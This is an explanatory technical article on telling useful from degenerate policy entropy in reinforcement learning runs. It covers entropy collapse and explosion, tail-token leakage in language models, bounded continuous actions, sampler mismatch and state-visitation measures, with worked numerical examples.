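# Telling useful from degenerate policy entropy in long reinforcement learning runs

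## What policy entropy measures and why its average can mislead

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and reward. An agent, which may be a simulated robot, a maze-solving program or a language model answering mathematics problems, tries something, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Policy entropy measures how random the agent's choices are. Engineers log it in most long training runs because an agent that always does the same thing cannot discover that something else works better. *Things to consider when debugging RL*, a checklist from the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch, includes among its first questions whether entropy is converging too quickly or too slowly. Its remedy is to adjust how much the training rewards randomness.

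But randomness is only a proxy for exploration. A robot can twitch at random without leaving its corner, and a language model can scatter meaningless words through its answers without trying a second way of solving the problem. In both cases entropy stays high, and anyone watching only the entropy curve would conclude that the agent is still exploring. This mistake is easiest to make when the training objective rewards entropy, because it then rewards any kind of randomness.

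### Policies, returns and updates

A policy is the rule, here a neural network, that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a robot, an action is a set of motor commands. For a language model, it is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the situation is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The return is the total reward of an episode. A language model working on problems with checkable answers usually gets a single reward at the end, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

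Policy-gradient methods adjust the network to raise the expected return. The agent samples some attempts, and the update makes the actions in better-than-expected attempts more probable and the actions in worse ones less probable. The advantage measures how much better than expected an attempt was, and equals the return minus some baseline. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) describes two widely used versions of the method. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) takes several updates from one batch of attempts, and it clips the objective so that there is no gain from moving an action's probability more than a set ratio, often 20%, from its value when the batch was sampled. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping but takes its baseline from a group of attempts at the same prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the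 group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, the mean is 0.25, each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at some step of the run. Engineers score checkpoints on held-out tasks, which are never used in training, and can return to an earlier checkpoint when a run goes wrong.

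### Entropy for one choice and for a whole run

For a single decision in situation s, with π(a|s) the probability of action a, the entropy is

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

With the natural logarithm, the unit of entropy is the nat. Entropy is zero when one option is certain and ln n when n options are equally likely, which is 0.693 nats for two options and 11.5 for a hundred thousand. exp(H) is the number of equally likely options that would give an entropy of H. For continuous actions such as motor torques, an integral replaces the sum, and entropy can be negative.

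The curve on a language model's training dashboard is an average of averages. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, write it as a mean over the tokens t of an answer y, and then over prompts x and sampled answers:

H(π) = E over x, y of [ (1/|y|) Σₜ H(x, y up to t) ]

In their main experiments, one training step covers 256 answers of up to 3,000 tokens each, so each point on the entropy curve can average over as many as 768,000 token choices.

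Entropy describes one distribution by itself. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two:

KL(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) )

The KL divergence between p and q is zero only when they are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value. Many training objectives include a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy, a frozen copy of the model. KL divergence can be large even when entropy hasn't changed. If a policy goes from choosing A over B nine times in ten to choosing B over A nine times in ten, its entropy stays at 0.325 nats, but its KL divergence from the original policy is 1.76 nats.

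### Why reward lowers entropy, and why engineers pay to keep it up

Reward training usually makes a policy less random unless something counteracts it. *What Broke &amp; Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training on small hardware budgets, describes this as a feedback loop. Reward raises the probability of whatever worked, which concentrates the distribution. The policy then tries fewer alternatives, so its next success is likely to come from the same narrow set.

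Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that, to a first approximation, raising a token's score lowers the entropy H at that position if the token's probability is above exp(−H), and raises the entropy if the probability is below that threshold. For example, if a model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, the entropy is 0.673 nats and the threshold is 0.51. Rewarding the more likely token therefore lowers the entropy, and rewarding the less likely one raises it.

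So entropy does not fall automatically. Wang and colleagues show that the two kinds of push cancel on average over the tokens a policy itself samples, provided that advantage is unrelated to probability. In practice the two are related. Petrenko and colleagues explain that entropy falls when high advantages go to actions that were already likely, and one would expect likely actions to earn high advantages if a model's likely answers are right more often than its unlikely ones. Sampling adds to the effect. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces collapse mainly to rewarded tokens, because likely tokens are sampled more often and each success amplifies them again. The drop can be fast. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with GRPO, entropy started near 0.25 nats, fell steeply within the first 50 steps and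 soon came close to zero.

Training is meant to remove some of a policy's entropy. As Petrenko and colleagues point out, a finite decision problem always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, so a perfectly trained agent could have zero entropy. The worry is that entropy falls too early, leaving the agent stuck with a mediocre policy.

That worry produced the entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards the policy for higher entropy:

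objective = expected return + β × entropy

The coefficient β sets the weight of the entropy bonus. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which introduced an influential algorithm for training game-playing and control agents, reported that the bonus improved exploration by discouraging early convergence on inferior deterministic policies. Results with language models are more mixed. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports little gain and attributes this to the enormous number of possible responses, of which very few are good. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports strong results both with and without a bonus.

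### Collapse and explosion

Entropy collapse is a fall in entropy to the point where the policy repeats itself and stops improving. *Long-MDR* (2026), a paper on training agents for long research tasks, treats falling entropy as collapse only if the fall is sustained and the reward has also stopped rising; otherwise the policy may just be converging on good behaviour. When it detects collapse, its procedure returns to the last checkpoint before the collapse, restores the network and the optimiser's internal state, and resumes with a stronger bonus and a lower learning rate. Under GRPO, a collapsed policy gets stuck because near-identical answers earn identical rewards, so the advantages vanish and further steps barely change the policy.

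Entropy explosion is the opposite failure, in which entropy rises uncontrollably and noise overwhelms learning. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately caused one at step 40 by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy coefficient of β = 0.005. A coefficient of 0.001 did not have this effect, so a fivefold increase was enough to cause the explosion. On a sample competition problem, the exploded model's probabilities for the first token were close to uniform over the whole vocabulary. Its entropy was high at nearly every position of the answer, whereas the original model had been uncertain at only a few, and its text had become gibberish. They tentatively suggest that a strange token makes the context stranger, which makes the next prediction less certain too. The safe range also depends on the training data, since the Magistral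 runs described later gave opposite results when the same bonus was used on two datasets.

Anyone can spot a full explosion on a dashboard. A small leak of probability into nonsense is harder, because it looks like healthy exploration.

### A one per cent leak

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. One token in 20 is a fork, where the model is equally likely to take either of two routes to a solution. At the other 19, it is certain of the next token. Entropy is ln 2 = 0.693 nats at the fork and zero at the other tokens, so the mean is 0.693 / 20, or about 0.035 nats per token.

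If we now spread 1% of the probability at every position evenly over the whole vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token receives 0.01 / 100,000 = 10⁻⁷. That is negligible for any one token, but −ln(10⁻⁷) is 16.1, so the tail contributes 0.01 × 16.1 = 0.161 nats at every position. The plausible tokens contribute 0.99 × −ln(0.99) = 0.010 nats at a position where the next token was certain and 0.99 × −ln(0.495) = 0.696 nats at a fork, both slightly more than before.

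| Entropy in nats | Certain token (19 in 20) | Fork (1 in 20) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the leak | 0 | 0.693 | 0.035 |
| After: plausible tokens | 0.010 | 0.696 | 0.044 |
| After: the rest of the vocabulary | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| After: total | 0.171 | 0.857 | 0.205 |

The mean has risen almost sixfold, and nearly four fifths of the new mean comes from junk tokens. Each fork still has two routes. A 1,000-token answer now contains about ten junk tokens (1,000 × 0.01), and the chance of it containing none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly one in 23,000.

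Without the leak, it would take a great deal of real exploration to raise the mean to 0.205. About six tokens in 20 would have to be two-way forks with equal odds, or every existing fork would need about 61 equally likely routes. Mean entropy alone cannot distinguish either of these models from the leaking one.

The leak is a simplified version of an argument by Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *TRE*. They reason that if a bonus shifts total probability ε onto invalid tokens at each step, the probability that an answer of T tokens stays coherent scales as (1 − ε)ᵀ. This assumes that one bad token ruins everything after it, which is too strict for a model that can recover from a stray word. Still, their experiments show the dependence on length that the formula predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, using PPO with and without a bonus, and varied the limit on answer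 length. On competition mathematics, a mild bonus helped at a limit of 512 tokens, but every coefficient they tried hurt performance at limits of 4,096 and above. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to hit a target, their strongest bonus lowered the score by 30 points at a limit of 32 tokens. At 512 tokens it lowered the score by 64.1 points, from 64.12% to almost zero.

An entropy bonus should raise the probability of tail tokens in particular, because almost all the unused entropy is in the tail. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than five of the 152,064 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B's vocabulary typically have a probability above one in a million. In the gradient of the entropy, each token's change in probability carries a factor of 1 + ln p, whose magnitude is about 1 for a token the model is nearly sure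 of and about 15 for a token at 10⁻⁷. Hu and colleagues offer this as a diagnostic of where the bonus applies pressure, and note that the actual update also depends on the network and the optimiser.

In the example, restricting the entropy calculation to the most likely tokens exposes the leak. The restricted calculation keeps only the top tokens that together hold 95% of the probability at each position and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. The entropy is then zero where one token is nearly certain and 0.693 at a fork, and the mean returns to 0.035. Huang et al. and Jiang et al. both build training bonuses on restricted entropies of this kind.

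### What else the average mixes together

Cutting off the tail would not solve the problem, because plausible tokens can differ only in wording. If the fork in the example were a choice between "so" and "therefore", the mean would still be 0.035 nats, but there would be only one route to the solution. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, therefore group correct answers by their core strategy and take the entropy over strategies. The exponential of that entropy is the effective number of solution modes. Two strategies used equally often count as two modes, however many phrasings each one has.

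The average also mixes successes with failures. For any one prompt, Yu and colleagues write mean token entropy as

H = p₊H₊ + p₋H₋

where p₊ and p₋ are the shares of right and wrong answers, and H₊ and H₋ are the mean entropies within each group. Say wrong answers average 0.4 nats and right ones 0.2. If the share of right answers climbs from 50% to 80%, the mean drops from 0.30 to 0.24 although neither group has changed at all. The assumption that wrong answers are the more random ones is realistic. Yu and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same questions at 12 endpoints, covering six training methods and two model sizes, and wrong answers had the higher entropy every time, clearly so in ten.

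Their runs also show that the level of entropy alone is a poor guide to whether training succeeded. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero in the first quarter of training, which would look like a failed run on most dashboards. Yet the 3-billion-parameter model finished at 61.0% on MATH500, a standard set of competition problems, up from 48.6% before training. However, the share of problems that the model could solve at least once in 64 tries fell from 92.8% to 85.6%. These are single runs on one family of models, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the runs are still valid counterexamples to judging success or failure by the entropy curve.

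The entropy curve is still useful. Petrenko and colleagues found that the total entropy a policy had experienced over training correlated positively with its test accuracy, and that methods whose entropy collapsed early did considerably worse, so an early drop is a good reason to look closer. High entropy gives much less reassurance, and this also holds outside language models. Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a policy can be random at every step and still stay trapped in a small region of its environment, while another with little randomness in any single action can produce widely different trajectories.

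### Useful and degenerate entropy

Randomness is therefore best classified by its effects. Useful entropy is randomness that leads to different outcomes whose rewards the policy can learn from. Degenerate entropy is randomness that raises the measured entropy without producing outcomes worth learning from. Verma draws nearly the same distinction, counting entropy as productive if it supports improvement on held-out tasks and as wasted if it does not. None of these definitions depends on the amount of entropy. In the running example, the original 0.035 nats can be useful and the 0.17 nats that the leak added are degenerate, even though the leak added about five times the original amount.

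Even the 0.035 is useful only if one route tends to reach the right answer and the other does not. A group of attempts will then contain both rewards, and GRPO can shift probability toward the better route. If both routes always succeed or both always fail, the policy is still choosing between different routes, but the reward doesn't distinguish them.

The drawback of a definition by outcome, for anyone supervising a run, is that the outcome comes late. By the time the held-out score has dropped, the computing time has been used and the best checkpoint may be hundreds of steps back. An engineer needs another measurement that changes before the score falls and takes little enough compute to log alongside entropy. The number of training steps between that change and the fall in the held-out score is the measurement's lead time. Two questions apply to each of the eight cases that follow, which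 range from simulated robots to language models trained for thousands of steps: which measurement separated useful entropy from degenerate entropy, and did it change before the score fell or only afterwards?

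## Simulated muscles: the entropy of the actions that are executed

In robot control, the entropy on a dashboard often describes numbers that never reach the robot. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train MyoLeg, a simulated human body with 80 muscles, to walk. Each muscle takes a command between 0 and 1, and the reward is for following a recorded human gait. The trained policy earned a high return, but it used the muscles almost as on/off switches, with 89% of its commands within 0.05 of 0 or 1.

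They first suspected that the muscle physics was pushing commands toward their limits. The simulator uses a filter to imitate the delay in a muscle's response. Bypassing the filter left 87% of commands near a limit, and making the muscles relax as quickly as they contract left 89%. Yet a policy that drove 14 motors on the same skeleton had only about 10% of its actions near a limit. That led them to examine the policy's probability distribution and the entropy bonus that shapes it.

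### One action in two spaces

For each actuator, the network outputs a mean μ, and training also adjusts a standard deviation σ. The agent samples a number u from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Since u can be any number but the actuator accepts only values from −1 to 1, the software converts u into an executed action a. It either clips u, so that 1.7 becomes 1, or applies a smooth S-shaped function such as tanh, which maps every number into that range.

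PPO implementations often compute entropy from the Gaussian, before the conversion. He et al. point out that soft actor-critic, another popular control algorithm, measures entropy after squashing, as does the PPO code in the simulation library Brax. Entropy curves from two libraries may therefore not be comparable.

A policy's Gaussian can have the same entropy whether the executed actions vary widely or hardly at all. With σ = 0.5, the Gaussian's entropy is 0.73 nats wherever its mean is. If the action range is −1 to 1 and the mean is 0, the actions spread over most of the range. If the mean is 3, only about three samples in 100,000 fall below 1, so after clipping the actuator receives the same command almost every time. For this reason, *Adaptive Variance for Changing Sparse-Reward Environments* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2019) uses the entropy after clipping to judge exploration. Its method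 increases the policy's variance when the success rate drops. When a simulated robot's environment was changed halfway through training, the clipped entropy jumped and then fell again as the policy adapted.

Too much variance also empties the middle of the range. Keep the mean at 0 and raise σ from 1 to 10:

| | σ = 1 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy before clipping, in nats | 1.42 | 3.72 |
| Samples outside the range | 32% | 92% |
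| Entropy of executed actions in 20 bins, in nats | 2.7 | 1.1 |

The usual entropy reading rises by ln 10, or 2.30 nats. But the entropy of the executed actions falls from the equivalent of about 15 equally likely bins to about three, because nearly every sample now ends up at −1 or 1.

The bins are necessary because clipping gives each end point of the range a nonzero probability. A probability density can't represent that, so the usual integral for continuous entropy no longer applies. Lin and colleagues instead integrate over the interior and add a −P ln P term for each end point. Their formula gives 1.31 nats at σ = 1 and 0.97 at σ = 10, so it also falls as σ grows. But the integral, unlike the end-point terms, depends on the units of measurement. Expressing the same range as −0.01 to 0.01 would change the results to −1.83 and 0.60 nats, making the wider policy look more random. Lin and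 colleagues avoid this problem by normalising all actions to the range −1 to 1. Bins that each cover a fixed share of the range give the same answer in any units, as long as the number of bins stays the same between runs.

### What each kind of entropy rewards

Before the bound, the entropy of a policy with independent actuators is

H(u) = Σᵢ ( ln σᵢ + ½ ln 2πe )

The mean doesn't appear in H(u), so a bonus on H(u) has no direct effect on it. The derivative of H(u) with respect to each muscle's ln σ is 1 at every σ. Doubling σ for all 80 muscles adds 80 × 0.693, or about 55 nats, whether σ goes from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 10 to 20. The bonus therefore keeps rewarding increases in σ long after they have stopped producing new actions.

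Squashing with tanh adds a term for the slope of the curve:

H(a) = H(u) + E[ Σᵢ ln(1 − tanh² uᵢ) ]

The slope, 1 − tanh² u, is 1 in the middle and almost 0 far out, where the curve flattens and many different values of u produce nearly the same action. The logarithm of the slope has derivative −2 tanh u. Since u is μ plus σ times standard normal noise, shifting μ shifts u by the same amount, and therefore

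∂H(a)/∂μ = −2 E[tanh u]

∂H(a)/∂ln σ = 1 − 2σ² E[1 − tanh² u]

On average, tanh u has the same sign as the mean, so moving the mean toward zero increases H(a), and a bonus on H(a) always pulls the mean in that direction. The bonus rewards widening the policy only up to a point. For a centred policy, H(a) peaks at a σ slightly below 0.9, and any further widening lowers it.

When actions range from −1 to 1, H(a) cannot exceed ln 2, the entropy of a uniform distribution on that range. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) suggest that tanh might work better with entropy bonuses because of such a ceiling. They trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated bodies, and rewarding or enforcing entropy clearly helped on only one, so even well-measured entropy does not guarantee a better policy.

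The turning point matters for methods that try to guarantee a minimum of randomness. *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (Kang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) treats the bounded policy's entropy as the Gaussian's entropy minus a non-negative correction, and raises the Gaussian's entropy to compensate. With tanh, widening the Gaussian can compensate only up to the turning point.

### The mean and the variance, separately

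If a policy's actions are mostly at their limits, reducing its variance may fix the problem, depending on where its means are. He and colleagues took the situations their clipped policy had visited and recalculated the share of actions near a bound after changing the mean, the variance or both.

| Share of actions near a bound | Learned σ | σ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mean | 89.07% | 83.83% |
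| Mean moved to the centre | 77.51% | 0% |

Either factor alone could produce most of the effect. Without any randomness, the share would have been only about five percentage points lower, because 82% of the means were outside the range from 0 to 1.

To test the role of the bonus, He and colleagues then trained new policies that used tanh instead of clipping. One group had a bonus for entropy measured before the bound, one had a bonus for entropy measured after it, and one had no bonus. Both bonuses used a coefficient of 0.001. Each group had three random seeds and ran for 145 million steps. The slope of tanh cancels out of PPO's probability ratio, so moving the entropy measurement changes nothing else in the objective.

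| MyoLeg, average of three seeds | Bonus before the bound | No bonus | Bonus after the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ln σ (0 at the start) | +0.88 | −0.69 | −0.57 |
| Actions near a bound | 71.42% | 29.76% | 18.83% |
| With σ set to 0 | 60.72% | 25.67% | 11.62% |
| With the mean at the centre | 51.80% | 1.53% | 2.43% |
| Return | 13,829 | 16,011 | 15,539 |

In the first condition, the usual entropy reading rose by about 71 nats over the run, or 0.88 nats for each of the 80 muscles, and finished 126 nats above the reading in the condition without a bonus. The first policy earned the lowest return and issued most of its commands near the two extremes, although someone comparing only the entropy curves would have judged it by far the better explorer.

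However, that policy's gait had come to depend on the noise. When He and colleagues switched off sampling and executed only the mean action, its return dropped from 13,829 to 899. The other two policies' returns also dropped a good deal.

The forces on the mean matched the derivation. In late training, the bonus after the bound pushed almost every component inward, while the bonus before the bound exerted exactly zero force. The means drifted furthest out in the condition where the bonus exerted no force on them, and the reason for this is less clear. The reward part of the update showed no strong outward push. One plausible explanation is that, with a typical σ of about 2.4, the network has to output extreme means to keep a muscle reliably active or inactive.

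### Dog-Stand and the limits of the finding

The pattern held on a second task, Dog-Stand, in which a simulated dog with 38 actuators learns to stand. He and colleagues used a separate PPO implementation and trained each policy for three million steps. The shares near a bound were 45.57% with the bonus before the bound, 23.64% without a bonus and 5.26% with the bonus after the bound. The order was the same for every seed. It also stayed the same when they scored all the policies on the same situations and when they varied the threshold for "near a bound" from 1% to 10% of the range. The policy trained with the bonus before the bound jumped directly from one extreme to the other 4.7 times a second per actuator, compared with 0.06 times for the policy trained with the bonus after it.

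Here, though, σ fell late in training even with the bonus applied before the bound. The bonus kept σ higher than it would otherwise have been but did not make it rise.

He and colleagues also trained two sets of dogs without an entropy bonus, penalising extreme means directly. Both penalties centred the means at least as well as the bonus after the bound. The penalty on μ² produced almost the same distribution of means as that bonus, with an average size of 0.475 against 0.489. But its policies ended with less variance and a return of 465, against 594 for the bonus. Centred means therefore don't explain the higher return. The bonus's greater remaining variance might, but the two objectives change the whole course of training, so the experiment can't show whether it does.

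The returns don't support a general rule about which bonus to use either. The bonus after the bound was best for standing in all three seeds, but no bonus was best for walking in all three. He and colleagues tested only one algorithm, one coefficient and one kind of Gaussian policy, with the same σ in every situation, all in simulation.

Control at the limits isn't necessarily bad, either. The study cites work by Seyde and colleagues from 2021 in which policies solved a range of control tasks using only the two extremes. On MyoLeg, extremes weren't necessary. A policy based on the Beta distribution, which is bounded, earned a competitive return while keeping 85% of its actions away from the limits. A high share of actions near the limits is therefore a reason to distrust the usual entropy reading, but only weak evidence that the policy is poor. The study also doesn't show how early these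 measurements could warn of a decline in return, because it compares late-stage policies and doesn't follow the measurements through a decline.

### Masked and duplicate actions

Discrete actions can have the same problem without any clipping, because many environments mask actions that are illegal at a given moment. If a policy spreads its probability evenly over ten moves, of which only two are legal, its raw entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. After masking, the agent chooses evenly between two moves, so the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Raw entropy can also be too low. A policy that puts 98% on an illegal move and 1% on each of two legal ones has a raw entropy of 0.11 nats, but its entropy after masking is also 0.69 nats.

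The remedy is to set the masked probabilities to zero and rescale the rest to sum to one before computing the entropy. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) applies the same operation to language models, with a mask that removes unlikely words.

Duplicate actions need a different correction. Imagine a game controller with six buttons, five of which make the character jump while the sixth makes it duck. A policy that presses all six equally often has an entropy of ln 6, or 1.79 nats. Its effects are much less varied, with jumping five times in six and ducking once, for an entropy of 0.45 nats. The difference is exactly the randomness in which jump button it presses:

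1.79 = 0.45 + (5/6) × ln 5

The second term is entirely degenerate. A bonus on button entropy would also distort the agent's behaviour by pushing it to jump five times as often as it ducks, whereas a bonus on the entropy of effects would push it to do both equally often. In a simulator, an engineer can find duplicate actions by restoring the same state, trying each action and comparing the results. The test has to cover many states, since buttons that do the same thing in one state may do different things in another.

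### Language models with a truncated sampler

The software that generates a language model's answers often does something equivalent to clipping. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each position, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If the trainer computes entropy over the full vocabulary, it is measuring a different distribution from the one the answers were sampled from. With top-p set to 0.95, the leaking model from the previous section would never emit a junk token, but the junk tokens would still add to its logged entropy.

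Truncation can also drive the logged entropy up. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) starts from the standard result that adding a constant c to every advantage does not change the average update if the sampler and the trainer use the same distribution. With truncation, the average change in the tokens' scores is instead proportional to c(μ − π), where μ here is the sampler's probabilities and π the trainer's. The discarded tokens have μ = 0. If c is negative, the update lowers the scores of the kept tokens and raises those of the discarded ones, so probability moves to tokens that the sampler does not sample. If c is positive, the policy becomes sharper.

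Such a constant can arise in GRPO even though the advantages sum to zero within a group, because many implementations weight every token equally and long answers have more tokens. Suppose six answers of 500 tokens are right and two answers of 2,000 tokens are wrong. Without the division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.25 and −0.75, which sum to zero over answers but average −0.32 over tokens. Counting answers that hit the length limit as failures makes a negative average more likely.

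In the experiments, a model with two billion parameters learned mathematics with top-k at 20 and top-p at 0.95. When over-length answers counted as failures, entropy rose from 0.30 nats to more than 0.5 by step 17 in all three runs. Accuracy on held-out problems fell from 45.8% to 28.1% at step 25 and to zero at step 50. By then, entropy on a fixed set of texts had reached 4.4 to 5.5 nats per token. Sampling from at most 20 tokens limits entropy to ln 20, or 3.0 nats, so at least 1.4 nats of the measured entropy came from tokens the sampler could not choose.

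Truncation alone did not cause the damage. When the trainer rescaled its probabilities over the tokens that the sampler had kept, entropy stayed below its starting value and accuracy averaged 69.2% at step 100. A more common correction, which weights each sampled token by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's, left 98% of the effect. Under truncation, that ratio is the same for every kept token at a position, so it shrinks the update slightly without changing its direction.

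Wang, Steeves and Liu also tracked a possible early signal, the sharpness gap. It measures how strongly a constant shift in the advantages would change entropy at a given position, and it is zero when sampler and trainer agree. The average gap rose more than tenfold before entropy neared its peak. It is harder to tell whether the gap rose before accuracy fell, because they scored held-out problems only every 25 steps. In a variant that removed the length imbalance, accuracy was still improving at step 25, entropy passed 0.5 nats around step 35, and accuracy had collapsed to 23% by step 50.

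Their survey suggests that the problem is avoidable and fairly uncommon in public work. Of 55 recipes that disclosed their training sampler, seven left a mismatch uncorrected. The mismatch can be hard to notice because the popular inference engine vLLM returns each token's probability before truncation by default. These probabilities can appear to match the trainer's perfectly while the sampler is discarding tokens.

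Even without truncation, the generation and training engines can assign somewhat different probabilities to the same tokens, a mismatch that Killian (2026) studies in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. *Beyond Precision* (2026) explains that adding floating-point numbers in a different order is enough to cause this. In *AIS* (2026), which used low-precision samplers to save compute, the KL divergence between sampler and trainer increased throughout training as the policy sharpened. In multi-turn agents, the sampler may also see a shortened history while the trainer rescores the same tokens with the full one, as *RTPO* (2026) describes. For comparison, *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports a KL divergence of around 0.001 with truncation switched off.

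### What to log

For a continuous policy with bounded actions, log these alongside the usual entropy:

- **Executed-action entropy**, in 20 equal bins per actuator. Calculate the bin probabilities from μ and σ in each visited situation, then average the entropies. Pooling the actions of all situations into one histogram would make a perfectly deterministic policy look random.
- **The share of actions near a bound**, which is the probability in the two outermost bins.
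- **The same share with σ set to 0, and again with the mean at the centre.**

All of these can be computed from μ and σ without extra simulation. If the usual entropy rises while the executed entropy falls, the added randomness is degenerate. He and colleagues' split then shows which fix to try. If the share is high only with the learned σ, reducing the variance may be enough. If it is high even with σ set to 0, the policy needs a penalty on its means or a bonus for entropy measured after the actions are bounded.

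For discrete actions, log the entropy after masking and, where the duplicates are known, the entropy over distinct effects.

For a language model, it helps to log the entropy of the truncated and rescaled distribution next to that of the full vocabulary, and to have the sampler return its probabilities after truncation. The total probability of the kept tokens is also useful to log, because its negative logarithm is exactly the KL divergence from the sampler's truncated distribution to the trainer's full one. A total of 99% means a divergence of about 0.01 nats. Wang, Steeves and Liu recommend also logging the token-weighted average advantage and the average sharpness gap.

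## Corridors, mazes and solved problems: what the agent actually reaches

A long series of random actions can leave an agent close to where it started, even when every sampled action reaches the environment unchanged. Imagine two walkers in the middle of a long corridor divided into cells. One tosses a fair coin before every step to choose left or right, while the other tosses it once and keeps going in that direction.

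The first walker has the highest possible entropy at every step, 0.693 nats. The second has 0.693 nats at the first step and zero at the other 99, for an average of 0.007. After 100 steps, the second walker has visited 101 cells, including its starting cell. The first has visited about 16 on average, because it often returns to cells it has already visited. The expected number of distinct cells it visits in n steps grows roughly as √(8n/π), so walking four times as long only doubles it.

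If there is a reward 30 cells to the right, the second walker finds it in half of its episodes, and the first in about one in 380. The policy has nothing to learn from until an episode reaches the reward. The second walker's single coin toss is therefore far more useful, even though the first walker would be a hundred times higher on the entropy curve.

### Counting states instead of actions

To measure what the walkers reach, let d(s) be the share of time steps that an agent spends in state s. The state-visitation entropy is

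H(d) = −Σₛ d(s) ln d(s)

Visitation entropy uses the same formula as policy entropy, applied to places instead of actions. Over many 100-step episodes, it is about 3.4 nats for the first walker and 5.3 nats for the second, equivalent to visiting just under 30 and about 200 cells equally often. Dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of valid states gives a scale from 0 to 1, which *Learning Complementary Routes for Scouting Persimmon Orchards during Shoot Growth with CoverShare* (2026) uses to compare environments of different sizes. Coverage is a simpler measure, the number of distinct states visited divided by the number available.

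A drop in coverage over a sliding window, such as the last 1,000 episodes, can show that a policy has narrowed, whereas coverage over a whole run never falls. The window also has to span more than one episode. A third walker that always goes right visits 101 cells per episode, the same as the second, but over 1,000 episodes it still visits only 101 while the second visits 201. Every window should contain the same number of steps, because longer samples tend to include more states.

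Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, made visitation entropy itself a training objective. Their algorithm builds a mixture of policies. In each round, it estimates where the mixture spends its time, sets a reward that is high in rarely visited states, trains a new policy on that reward and adds it to the mixture. The agent picks one policy from the mixture at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end, much as the second walker keeps its direction. In proof-of-concept experiments on a simulated four-legged robot, as the mixture grew, the agent reached more distinct positions in the same number of steps.

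More recently, in *SUN*, Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to pursue goals that were both rarely visited and within reach. Across gridworlds and simulated control tasks, these agents' coverage, averaged over training, was 0.86, compared with 0.40 for an agent that chose actions uniformly at random, even though a uniform policy has the highest possible action entropy.

Their results also show why coverage and visitation entropy should be measured together. In the gridworlds, every method eventually visited every reachable cell, but some methods spent most of their time in a few cells, and only the entropy showed this. On a pendulum task, their method's visitation entropy fell during training for a good reason. The pendulum can reach some rare positions only by building up momentum, so it has to swing through the same common positions repeatedly.

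### The noisy television

Large environments have too many states to count, so many methods reward a stand-in for novelty. A popular stand-in is prediction error. The agent trains a model to predict what it will observe next and earns a bonus when the prediction is wrong, on the theory that unfamiliar places are hard to predict.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested this in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with the agent starting in the room furthest from the goal. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. With a bonus for prediction error, the agent typically learned to reach it every time. Then they put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal.

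The television attracts the agent because no amount of learning makes it predictable. Even with a perfect model, the expected bonus equals the entropy of what happens next, so the agent seeks out the most random thing it can find. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) separates several causes of prediction error, including too little experience, true randomness and a model too limited for the task. Only too little experience is a reason to explore. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, and the first proposed remedy to the same period. That remedy rewards errors that shrink over time, since errors on pure noise never do. Another remedy is to predict only the features of the scene that the agent can affect, but this fails when the agent can change the channel, because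 it then affects the screen.

Counting states avoids the noisy-television problem only if the definition of a state leaves out the screen. For example, a gridworld in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) has 900 cells, and each visit to a cell in the right half produces a fresh random pattern of 200 bits. An agent that stands still in one of those cells for 1,000 steps has zero visitation entropy over positions, but it almost certainly sees 1,000 different observations, so its entropy over observations is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Visiting all 450 cells of the quiet left half equally often would give at most ln 450, or 6.1 nats.

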